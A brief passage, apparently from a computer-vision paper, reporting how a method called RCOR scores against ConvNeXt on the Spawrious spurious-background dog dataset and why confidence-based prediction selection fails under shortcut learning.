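RCOR did less well on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures in which each breed of dog has its own background in training and a different one in testing. ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole images and 94.3% on crops, but RCOR scored 83.0%. RCOR uses whichever prediction is more confident, and a network that has learned a shortcut can make wrong predictions with high confidence.
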